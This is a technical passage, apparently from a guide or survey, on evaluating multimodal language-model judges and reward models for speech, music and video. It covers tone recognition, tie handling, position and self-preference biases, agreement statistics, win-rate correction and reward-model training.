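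A simple calculation shows how much the Gemini models lost. Let h be a judge's accuracy at hearing and c its accuracy at choosing. If the errors are independent, a judge that first labels the emotion and then chooses should be right with probability

h × c + (1 − h) × (1 − c).

The last term covers cases in which a wrong label and a wrong choice cancel out. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives 0.820 × 0.943 + 0.180 × 0.057, or 78.4%. The model scored exactly that when judging from its own labels, but only 60.1% when judging directly from the audio, so writing the emotion down first raised its score by 18 points.

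Scores also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't mention tone, no judge scored above 55.2% from audio. Asking the judge to focus on tone, without telling it to ignore the words, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.1% to 61.8%. Tone therefore probably has little influence on the verdict when a developer uses an ordinary "which reply is better?" prompt.

### People's results on the same items

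Seven independent listeners scored 54% to 72% on samples of the single-turn items, about the same as the better Gemini models. One of the researchers scored 100% on 25 items. The labels record which emotion the speech generator was supposed to produce, and an independent listener may not recognise a synthetic "surprised" voice from one sentence. The single-turn results are poor evidence that models judge tone worse than ordinary listeners. But the recordings must differ audibly, since Gemini 3 Pro matched 91% of them correctly when it could compare both versions.

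Human listeners and model judges are much easier to compare on the multi-turn items. Four independent listeners scored between about 88% and 94%, while no judge scored above 54.5% from the audio, even when prompted to look for a change in the user's emotion and consider the cause.

| Judge, multi-turn items | Hearing, per turn | Choosing | Judging from audio | Judging from own labels | Matching |
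|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 70.3% | 51.6% | 61.9% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 69.2% | 53.0% | 59.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 59.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8% | 67.1% | 53.9% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 65.5% | 52.3% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 52.3% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 51.6% |

The high hearing scores are for single turns. Conversations average about five user turns, so a judge that is right on 88.9% of turns would get all five right only about 55% of the time if its errors were independent. Even when given the correct emotions in writing, the best model picked the right reply only 70% of the time. Written labels helped less here because the judge still had to work out what had upset the user.

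The listeners could read a transcript while they listened, but giving the models the same transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 55.9%. Synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the failures either, since the error pattern on single-turn items was very similar with recordings of human actors.

Google has since released newer Gemini models, and the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 models are older still, so these figures don't show how well a judge chosen at the end of 2026 would do. Miller and colleagues published their items and code, so a developer can run the audit on a newer model.

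### Ties, different sentences and order

Another way to test how well a model judges audio is to ask it which of two recordings better fits an instruction, such as "whisper" or "stress this word". *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) does this with 5,175 pairs of human recordings, compared on style, speed, emphasis, age and gender. In nearly half the pairs, both recordings fit the instruction or neither does, so the correct answer is a tie. Six people judged a sample of 250 pairs.

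| Judge | All five criteria | Style, one better | Style, tie | Emphasis, one better | Emphasis, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 50.2% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 79.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 46.4% | 69.0% | 3.8% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 10.2% |
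| SpeechJudge | 33.8% | 63.4% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 4.7% |

The judges trailed people by 32 points on average, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, trailed by 17.7. Much of the gap comes from ties. Gemini did almost as well as people when one recording had the better style, but it usually named a winner when the two were tied. A developer using such a judge to check whether a voice is whispering should ask about each recording separately, because the winner of a comparison may not be whispering.

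SpeechJudge did worst, although it had been the best judge of naturalness. Its training data consisted only of comparisons of which clip sounded more natural, with no ties. It also favoured the second recording, and its accuracy was on average 29.4 points higher when the correct answer came second. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model from which Zhang and colleagues trained it, favoured the first. Training a judge can reverse its position bias, so developers should measure the bias again afterwards.

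On style, Gemini's accuracy fell from 83.8% on pairs with the same sentence to 36.6% on pairs with different sentences, while people's accuracy barely changed. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the words. However, the pairs with different sentences also include a larger share of ties, which every judge found difficult. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the style pairs use the same sentence. SpeechJudge scored 65.6% on these same-sentence pairs but got almost no ties right, so at least 62% of these pairs must have a winner. At least 54% of the pairs with different sentences must then be ties.

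If every same-sentence pair has a winner, Gemini's accuracy on pairs with a winner fell only from 84% to about 74%. The words may still have misled it, but probably much less than the original comparison suggests.

Studies also score ties differently. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a test of generated conversations with several speakers, gives half a point when either the judge or the human majority declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Its judge scored between 66% and 82%, depending on the criterion. A judge that always declared a tie would score at least 50% under this rule, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Jeon and colleagues, whose scoring was stricter.

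### Writing down the tone first

Yang and colleagues found that general models often infer how someone sounds from what they say. In its reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-audio built a plausible situation from the words and then overlooked or invented the tone. This is a natural shortcut because people who talk about bad news usually sound sad, but it fails when the words are neutral, as in the remark about the mall.

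Their staged judge uses separate models to identify the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. They trained these models on the same sentences spoken in different ways, so the right label could not be inferred from the words. Whisper transcribes the speech, and another model, AudioReasoner, describes the tone of the assistant's reply. A text model then uses all these outputs to score the reply from 1 to 5.

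The table shows Pearson correlations with the scores of three human experts.

| Judge | Emotion | Sarcasm | Age | Gender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio, listening directly | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| Staged, trained on different sentences | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| Staged, trained on repeated sentences | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.821 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Staged, with the user's correct labels | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.862 | 0.702 | 0.776 |

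Separating the steps produced most of the improvement, and training on repeated sentences added a little more. The results agree with Miller and colleagues' finding that Gemini judged better from its own written labels. *GSRM* (2026), a study of speech naturalness, also concludes that general models have more trouble extracting fine vocal cues than reasoning about them.

However, the replies varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The experts gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 to the best set of replies and 1.3 to a deliberately bad set. The judge may be less accurate when all the replies are reasonable, which matters if a developer uses its scores as a reward to train a voice assistant.

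Reducing a voice to an emotion label can also discard too much. With the user's correct labels, the judge's correlation was 0.757 with no information about how the reply sounded, 0.776 with a description of its tone, and 0.731 with an emotion label instead. A reassuring or apologetic voice doesn't fit well into categories such as "happy" or "sad", so a label can mislead the text model. It is better to give the judge a short description of the reply's tone and keep the recording for cases that need a second check.

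The age and gender criteria need caution for a different reason. In one example, the better reply to a request for gym clothes depends on whether the voice sounds male or female. A judge that applies this criterion rewards the assistant for guessing the user's gender, which some users may not want.

### Music and sound effects

There is much less evidence about judges of music. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla, Solak and colleagues collected 15,000 comparisons of 6,000 songs by 12 generators from 2,500 people. They used the comparisons to test automatic metrics and made the data public, so a developer could also use them to test a language-model judge. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists predictors of aesthetic scores, such as enjoyment and production quality, among the available tools. The predictors'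 developers have tested them on human ratings held back from training, but those tests don't show how well the predictors work on music from newer generators.

General models can grade music without special training, but their score for a song may depend mostly on its description. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) tests five judges for this and describes itself as the first audit of its kind for generated music. One test swaps a clip for another made from the same prompt. Experts have rated both clips, so the audit can measure whether the judge's score follows the rating of the new clip or the original. Other tests remove the sound or change the order of the clips.

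A developer can run a smaller version of this test with 50 prompts and two clips for each, one that people like and one that they don't. If the judge gives both clips nearly the same score, it is probably grading the prompt rather than the audio.

There is even less evidence on sound effects, apart from Jin and colleagues' test, in which general models performed near chance. Manakul and colleagues' instructions for voice assistants include whistling and animal noises, but their results combine these with accents, emotions and speaking styles. A judge that ranks voice assistants well may therefore be unable to tell a convincing dog's bark from a poor one.

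## Testing a judge against people before relying on it

A developer who plans to use a judge to grade thousands of Veo 3 and Sora 2 clips needs to test it on those clips, because published results come from other people's clips, raters and questions. Testing it takes a few hundred human labels and some checks that need no labels.

### Collecting the human labels

A developer should draw the sample at random from the outputs that the judge will grade, with both systems answering the same prompts. Disputed pairs should stay in the sample, because the judge will have to grade such pairs in use. At least three people should label each pair independently, answering the same written question as the judge and not knowing which system made which clip.

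The first figure to calculate is how often two people agree. If two raters choose the same clip in 78% of pairs, a judge that matches an individual rater 75% of the time is nearly as good as another rater. A judge usually agrees with a majority vote more often than with one person, because the vote cancels some individual mistakes, so the two rates shouldn't be compared directly.

The developer then measures the judge's agreement with people, first overall and then for each modality and each generator. A judge with good overall agreement can still fail on audio or favour one generator.

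### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of clips and the judge picks the majority's choice in 150. Its agreement is 75%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06,

or 6 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If only 50 of the pairs test the soundtrack, the margin for those is 12 points.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

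κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, then 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The same 75% can give a much lower kappa when the verdicts are uneven. If people and the judge each choose Veo 3 in 80% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and kappa falls to 0.22.

In the largest study of these measures, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments of text from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between answers, the judges matched people in 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. Even if one third of pairs matched by chance, 85% agreement would give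 a kappa of 0.78.

Ties probably account for much of the rest. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. If people call a quarter of the pairs ties and a judge never does, 85% agreement on the other pairs becomes 64% overall, and kappa is about 0.42. Developers should calculate percentage agreement and kappa on the same pairs.

The study also shows that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen3-8B gave almost identical verdicts when given the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but the answer in one position won 69% of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and the answer in one position won 62.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro split its verdicts almost evenly between the two positions. The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on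 MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

Norman and colleagues warn against extending their results to multimodal judges. Chance agreement is calculated the same way in any modality, and the difference between consistency and accuracy also applies to any modality, as Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts on edited images showed. But the size of each bias has to be measured again for each modality. The 21 text judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, while judges of spoken answers tended to pick the longer one when people saw no difference.

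### Correcting a win rate

A judge's mistakes also distort the comparison between two systems. In the table, people prefer Veo 3 in 120 of 200 pairs and Sora 2 in 80. Two invented judges each agree with people in 150 pairs, but their errors are split differently between the two systems.

| | Errors fall evenly | Judge favours Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees when people prefer Veo 3 | 90 of 120 (75%) | 102 of 120 (85%) |
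| Judge agrees when people prefer Sora 2 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Veo 3's win rate according to people | 60% | 60% |
| Veo 3's win rate according to the judge | 55% | 67% |
| Corrected, assuming 75% accuracy for both | 60% | 84% |
| Corrected with separate accuracies | 60% | 60% |

When errors fall evenly, more of Veo 3's wins turn into losses than the reverse, simply because it has more wins to lose. The judge therefore makes the systems look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

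true win rate = (p + s − 1) / (v + s − 1).

Here p is Veo 3's win rate according to the judge, v is the judge's accuracy when people prefer Veo 3, and s is its accuracy when they prefer Sora 2. For the first judge, (0.55 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) gives 0.60.

If the judge favours Veo 3, using its overall accuracy for both v and s worsens the estimate from 67% to 84%. Favouritism can also reverse the result. If people preferred Veo 3 in only 45% of pairs, the second judge would pick it in about 60%. Using separate accuracies for v and s corrects this, but only if they are measured on outputs from the same two systems.

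A judge's accuracy in one comparison may not hold in another. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, measured how often GPT-4o mini matched people's votes when comparing text answers from Claude Opus 4 with those of other models. When the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge matched 69% of the votes for Claude and 74% of the other votes. When it was Qwen3-235B, the judge matched 70% of the votes for Claude but only 44% of the other votes.

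People preferred Claude to Qwen3-235B 45% of the time. At these accuracies, the judge would report a win rate of about 62% for Claude, and correcting that with the accuracies from the Gemini comparison would give 84%. The accuracies are rough, since each pair comes from about 50 comparisons, but the bias is well established. In 1,000 random splits of the data, the uncorrected range for this comparison never contained the true win rate.

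Even a valid correction adds uncertainty. Suppose the evenly mistaken judge grades a very large number of new pairs, so that only the 200 labelled pairs limit the precision. The corrected win rate of 60% then has a margin of about 12 points. The human labels alone give 60% with a margin of 7 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that, when two systems are evenly matched, a judge that errs equally often in both directions needs about 85% accuracy before the correction works better than using the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on text comparisons from Chatbot Arena met their condition for this, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. Few of the multimodal judges described so far reach 85% accuracy when comparing pairs.

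A better method starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate in the sample).

If the judge picks Veo 3 less often in the other pairs than in the sample, the sample probably favoured Veo 3 slightly, so the estimate moves down. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's and is about 0.5 in the example. The margin shrinks from 7 points to 6, about as much as it would with 64 more human-labelled pairs. With 41 to 49 labelled pairs, this method gave ranges 27 to 30 points wide in tests by Chen and colleagues, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction formula.

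Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the labelled pairs have a different win rate from the rest, which may happen with old calibration data. A fresh random sample from the comparison at hand avoids this problem, and it also avoids relying on accuracies measured against a different opponent. Developers should therefore label new pairs for each important comparison instead of reusing one calibration set.

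### How agreement differs between modalities

*Modality Maturity Index* compares a judge with people on four kinds of output. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4) answered its 893 prompts with tools that generate images, speech and video. Human annotators marked each output correct or incorrect without a rubric. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the same outputs against written criteria, and an output counted as correct only if it met all of them.

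The study reports Scott's pi, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the combined verdicts of both sides. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Output | Judgments | Agreement | Scott's pi | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Image | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
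| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video has the highest agreement but only the third-highest pi. Its chance agreement of 63% means that about three-quarters of the video verdicts were the same, which made agreeing easier. Audio has the highest pi, though its lead over video could be due to chance. The audio tool generated speech (one criterion checks whether a voice pronounces "crochet" correctly), so the result doesn't apply to music or sound effects.

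The overall pi of 0.41 overstates how well the judge tells good outputs from bad ones of the same kind. The average for the four kinds, weighted by number of judgments, is 0.34. The overall figure is higher because some kinds of output succeed more often than others, and reflecting that difference raises a judge's overall pi even if it can't tell a good video from a bad one.

In 20 inspected cases where the judge accepted an output that a person rejected, the prompt had usually asked for an edit and the result departed too far from the original picture or video. The judge missed this even though it had the original. It also made plain errors, such as taking a 30-second recording for a 20-second one. In another 20 cases, where the judge rejected an output that a person accepted, many of the disagreements came from criteria that didn't allow for every good answer. Relaxing the rule that an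 output must meet every criterion raised agreement to 73.2% at most.

### Whether another judge would change the ranking

A result is not dependable if the choice of judge decides which system wins. *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested omni-modal models as video assistants, with 685 questions about 300 videos. Three text models judged the same answers from four models, comparing each answer with a human-written reference and a list of key points and grading it from 0 to 100.

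| Model | GPT-5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 53.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.2 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 44.0 |

First and last place stay the same. Second place changes hands under DeepSeek, by 0.2 points, so the benchmark can't separate MiMo from Qwen3-Omni.

Scores on smaller groups of questions are much less stable across judges. In one long video, three people make handicrafts and the assistant has to keep track of the objects. GPT-5 gave MiniCPM 50.0 on it, ahead of Qwen3-Omni and MiMo, while the other two judges gave MiniCPM 8.6 and placed it last. That video and two others have 47 questions between them, so a few verdicts can change its score a lot. A developer who reports scores for small categories should have a second judge grade them.

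Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because judges can share the same errors. Such agreement is most convincing here because each judge had a reference answer. Judges that had to watch the videos themselves might disagree more.

### Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge may favour its own outputs or those of related models. This is hard to measure because a strong model may give its own outputs high scores simply because they are good. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, addressed this by having 12 models caption 4,500 images and grade all the captions, producing 1.3 million scores. They adjusted for how generous each judge was, then measured how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions was above the 12 judges' average for those captions.

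All 12 models favoured their own captions. Without human-written reference captions, the self-preference score was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible score with 12 judges is about 3.3. The score measures how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds, so a judge that adds only a little to its own captions' ratings can still score high if the other judges agree closely.

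One caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored it below their own average, but Gemini gave it full marks. References didn't reliably reduce self-preference. They lowered GPT-4o's to 0.55 but raised Gemini's to 2.64.

Judges also tended to favour models from their own family. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average. This happened even though the judges were given only the image, the caption and sometimes the references, not the name of the model that wrote the caption. Hiding names is therefore not enough to prevent this bias, and a developer should choose a judge from a different family from the systems under test.

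Combining judges can also reduce bias. A weighted combination of five models reduced the preference for InternVL's captions from 3.03 to 0.34. It matched one set of human ratings as well as GPT-4o did and another slightly less well. The study covers only one-sentence captions, so the bias may differ for longer answers or generated video.

With human scores, a developer can look for favouritism directly by subtracting the human average from the judge's average for each system. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, published scores from Gemini 3 Pro and three people for three models on 280 items, on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences are:

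| Material | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Audio | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Video | +0.54 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Image | +0.19 | +0.02 | −0.37 |

Shih and colleagues describe the judge as slightly stricter than people, but it scored the Gemini model higher than people did on all four kinds of material. On video, people put Gemini 0.7 points ahead of the next model, and the judge put it 1.4 points ahead. The judge may be biased towards Gemini, or it may use more of the scale, which could also raise Gemini's scores because people rated it highest. Adding a strong model from another company would help distinguish these explanations. The judge and people ranked the three models in the same order, so comparing the rankings alone would not have revealed the problem.

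### Tests that need no human labels

A developer can find some of a judge's faults without human labels, so it makes sense to look for those before paying raters. Each test changes something for which the developer already knows how the verdict should respond.

| Test | With the bedroom clips | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Show Sora 2 first, then Veo 3 first | The verdict changes |
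| Show a copy | Compare a clip with itself | The judge names a winner |
| Replace one input | Give the clip a soundtrack from a street scene | The score for sound hardly falls |
| Add a defect | Delay the sound by half a second | The judge doesn't prefer the original |
| Rename the source | Exchange the labels "Veo 3" and "Sora 2" | The verdict follows the name |

Removing an input works best for understanding tasks, where the judge compares two text answers and can still respond without that input. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the images from two benchmarks of answers about pictures. GPT-4o's accuracy on the first fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and none of the six judges lost more than about 4 points on either benchmark. Removing the sound had a similarly small effect on the strongest judges in Chan and colleagues' test.

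One reason is that judges favoured whichever answer offered more detail. One question asked for a park's name, which wasn't visible in the picture. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name and said it was carved on a bench, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly. Judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when the more detailed answer was wrong than when it was right. The bias remained large after Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long.

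The test set can also be the reason a judge loses little accuracy when the image is removed. On the first benchmark, people preferred the less detailed answer in only 32% of pairs, so a judge could do well by choosing the more detailed answer without looking at the image. When the share was 50%, accuracy fell to about 55%. A developer should therefore include many pairs in which the more detailed answer is wrong. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8% when the judge first corrected the answers against the image and then compared the originals with the corrected version.

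For generated clips, replacing an input is more useful than removing it, because a judge may mark down a silent clip for its silence alone. The test should include defects of several sizes, since a judge that notices a two-second delay may miss one of 200 milliseconds. The smallest delay that the judge reliably detects shows which timing faults it is likely to miss. A trained judge can fail on even obvious defects, as the tests with reused video frames showed.

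Passing all these tests doesn't make a judge useful. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of text judges, reports a case that passed every test with copies but failed both of the paper's strict tests of usefulness. A judge that called every comparison a tie would pass the tests for order, copies and names, though it would fail the defect test. Even a judge that detects every planted defect may weigh real faults differently from people, and only human labels can show that.

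## Training a reward model that covers several modalities

If a judge fails these tests, a developer can train one on human preferences. The developer has to decide whether the new model should return only a score or write out its reasoning before choosing, and which preference data to train it on. Finding suitable data is harder for a model that grades audio, because most public preference data cover only text and images.

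### Models that return a score

In a scoring model, a small network called the reward head takes the place of the layer that predicts words, and it returns a single number. Each training example contains an output that people chose, with score r_c, and one that they rejected, with score r_r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the small image scorers also use, converts the two scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen output. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

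loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))).

Suppose the model gives the Veo 3 bedroom clip a score of 2 and the Sora 2 clip a score of 1. The predicted probability that people prefer the Veo 3 clip is 0.73. If they did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they preferred the Sora 2 clip, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores almost three times as hard in the other direction. A correct gap of 5 points leaves a loss below 0.01, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

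The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a developer can't tell from a score of 2 whether a clip is good enough to publish. A penalty on (r_c + r_r)² can keep scores close to zero, but *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy generally fell as the penalty's weight increased. It also reports no improvement from dividing scores by the logarithm of the answer's length to counter a preference for long answers.

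If people have rated each output on a fixed scale, a developer can instead minimise the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) uses both losses to train models of speech quality.

### Models that reason before choosing

A reasoning model reads both outputs, writes a critique and names a winner. It can learn by imitating example critiques, usually from a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning, which needs only the human choice. In the common method, GRPO, the model judges the same pair several times. A verdict that matches the human choice earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. Training then compares each reward R with the others for that pair:

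advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation.

If four of six attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.71 and each wrong one −1.41, and the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the right ones. If all six are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The most useful pairs are therefore those the model gets right only some of the time.

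A random choice is right half the time, so this reward can also reinforce a lucky guess with bad reasons. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained VA-Judger, which judges video clips with sound. Their annotators chose the better clip and marked the criteria behind their choice. Half of the reward is for picking the same clip as the annotators. The other half depends on the share of the marked criteria on which the model also scored that clip higher. Suppose an annotator prefers the Veo 3 clip for its audio quality and how well its sound matches the picture. If the model picks the Veo 3 clip but scores it higher only on audio quality, the reward is ½ × (1 + ½), or 0.75.

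### Cost, transparency and accuracy

Scoring models take much less compute to run than reasoning models. To rank eight answers, a scoring model processes each one once. Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model compare all 56 ordered pairs of eight answers and write an explanation each time. When they used it to train another model, they spent much of the training time waiting for its verdicts. However, a reasoning model also writes a critique that the developer can check, although a convincing critique may not be the real reason for the verdict.

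To compare the accuracy of several types of judge, Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 200,000 pairs of answers. The middle column below is recalculated from their results without the questions about social bias, because the preferred answer to those is always "unclear".

| Type of judge | Multimodal RewardBench | Without the bias questions | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 64.5% | 68.1% | 75.6% |
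| Written critique, then a score | 63.9% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| Choice without reasoning | 69.3% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Long reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% |
| Long reasoning, after reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 82.2% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

On the first benchmark, long reasoning alone did no better than a plain score once the bias questions were removed. Reinforcement learning added almost 11 points, with the largest gain on code. The scoring model still did better on VL-RewardBench, mostly because of its lead on general questions.

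R1-Reward's lead also didn't carry over to M-JudgeBench, where Chen and colleagues measured 44.5% for it and 50.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model with no training as a judge. UnifiedReward-Think, a reasoning version of UnifiedReward trained on a stronger model's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, did no better than the ordinary version (46.9% against 48.0%). For soundtracks, Qian and colleagues' small judge was far more accurate with a scoring layer than when it wrote its score as text. These results don't favour either type overall, so when a judge has to grade thousands of outputs during training, the choice may depend on how much compute each type needs.

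### How Jin and colleagues trained their models

Jin and colleagues trained one model of each type, using 317,000 preference pairs:

| What people or models compared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Text answers about images | 161,302 |
| Text answers to text prompts | 74,277 |
| Generated images | 70,008 |
| Generated video | 11,795 |
| Anything with sound | 0 |

The scoring model started from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts audio. Jin and colleagues froze its vision and audio encoders and trained only the language model and the reward head, which took four GPUs. Freezing the encoders prevents training data without sound from damaging the model's ability to process audio, but training then can't recover details the encoders leave out.

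About 248,000 of the pairs record a general preference, and the other 69,000 come with a written criterion. To make these, GPT-4o read an existing pair and wrote a criterion that favoured one of the outputs, which could be the one people had originally rejected. Three other models checked that the criterion supported the new label. During training, the criterion appears in the system message, so the reward model learns that the better output depends on the criterion. A developer could then ask the same model to reward either a lively soundtrack or a quiet one.

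General models judge less accurately by a given criterion when it conflicts with the output they would otherwise choose. Jin and colleagues first recorded which output each model chose without a criterion. When the right answer under the criterion differed from that choice, accuracy was 26 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The reasoning model started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't accept audio, and learned from 10,000 pairs by reinforcement learning alone, with no example critiques. On the seven tasks without audio in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.7%, excluding ties. The scoring model's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.5% on the same tasks. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, because the scoring model had over 30 times as much data and a different starting point.

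### What each kind of training data contributed

Jin and colleagues also trained the scoring model on parts of the data. The table shows accuracy without ties on six of the nine tasks.

| Training data | Text answers | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated video | Answers about audio | Generated sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 66.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 69.8% | 54.8% |
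| Text answers | 85.2% | 67.2% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 74.6% | 58.1% |
| Answers about images | 85.8% | 73.7% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 74.3% | 63.6% |
| Generated images and video | 59.8% | 55.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 63.5% | 58.8% |
| Everything | 85.8% | 72.8% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 66.4% |
| General preferences only | 62.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 59.3% | 66.2% |

Understanding and generation tasks interfered with each other. Training only on text answers, or only on answers about images, left the model close to chance when judging generated images and video. Training only on generated images and video made it 14 points worse at judging text. Training on the full mixture avoided both problems.

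Jin and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on mixed data generalises much better than one trained on a single modality. That is right for a model that has to cover everything, but on the four trained tasks the mixture was never clearly better than the best narrower set. Adding text would not have helped a developer who needs to grade only images and video.

Without the written criteria, accuracy on text answers fell to 62.3%, below the untrained model's 74.0%. The benchmark task is to pick the better output on a stated criterion, and the model had apparently learned fixed preferences that it applied instead. The criteria made almost no difference for generated sound.

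The improvements are most convincing on the five tasks with no training pairs of their own, because some benchmark prompts for the other tasks come from the same collections as the training data. Accuracy rose by 23 points on 3D objects, 17 on edited images, 12 on generated sound, 8 on answers about video and 6 on answers about audio. The large gain on 3D objects is unsurprising, since the model judged them from rendered images and its training included 70,000 pairs of images.

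### Why the improvement on generated sound looks larger with ties

The most surprising transfer is to generated sound. Although the training data contained no audio preferences, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 64.0% when ties were allowed, but only from 54.8% to 66.4% when they were not.

The task has 411 pairs, and the published percentages imply that people called only 15 of them ties. The trained model got 263 pairs right whether or not it was allowed to call a tie. The untrained model got 217 right when it had to name a winner, but only 90 when it could call a tie. It must have called many ties where people had a preference, so most of the 42-point gain in the setting that allowed ties came from correcting this error.

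As with the specialist scorers, Jin and colleagues set the cutoff for calling a tie at the score difference that gave the highest accuracy on the test labels. Scores of 1.4 and 1.1, for example, differ by 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives a tie and a cutoff of 0.1 gives a winner. If ties are rare in the test, the chosen cutoff can be near zero, so that the scoring model effectively never calls a tie. On generated sound, never calling a tie gets at most 15 of 411 pairs wrong, which lowers accuracy by at most 3.6 points. A prompted judge has to choose between a tie and a winner without any information about how rare ties are.

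The cutoff didn't make the model good at recognising ties, either. Across all nine tasks, people judged about 440 pairs to be ties, but allowing the model to predict ties raised its number of correct verdicts only from 2,420 to 2,428. A fairer test would set the cutoff on separate labelled pairs and give a prompted judge the same examples of what counts as a tie.

At least one published figure is inconsistent with this procedure. IXC-2.5-Reward, an earlier scoring model for text, images and video, is listed at 9.6% on edited images when ties are included, which is what a judge would score by calling every pair a tie. Based on its accuracy without ties, it should have reached at least 50.7% with the best cutoff.

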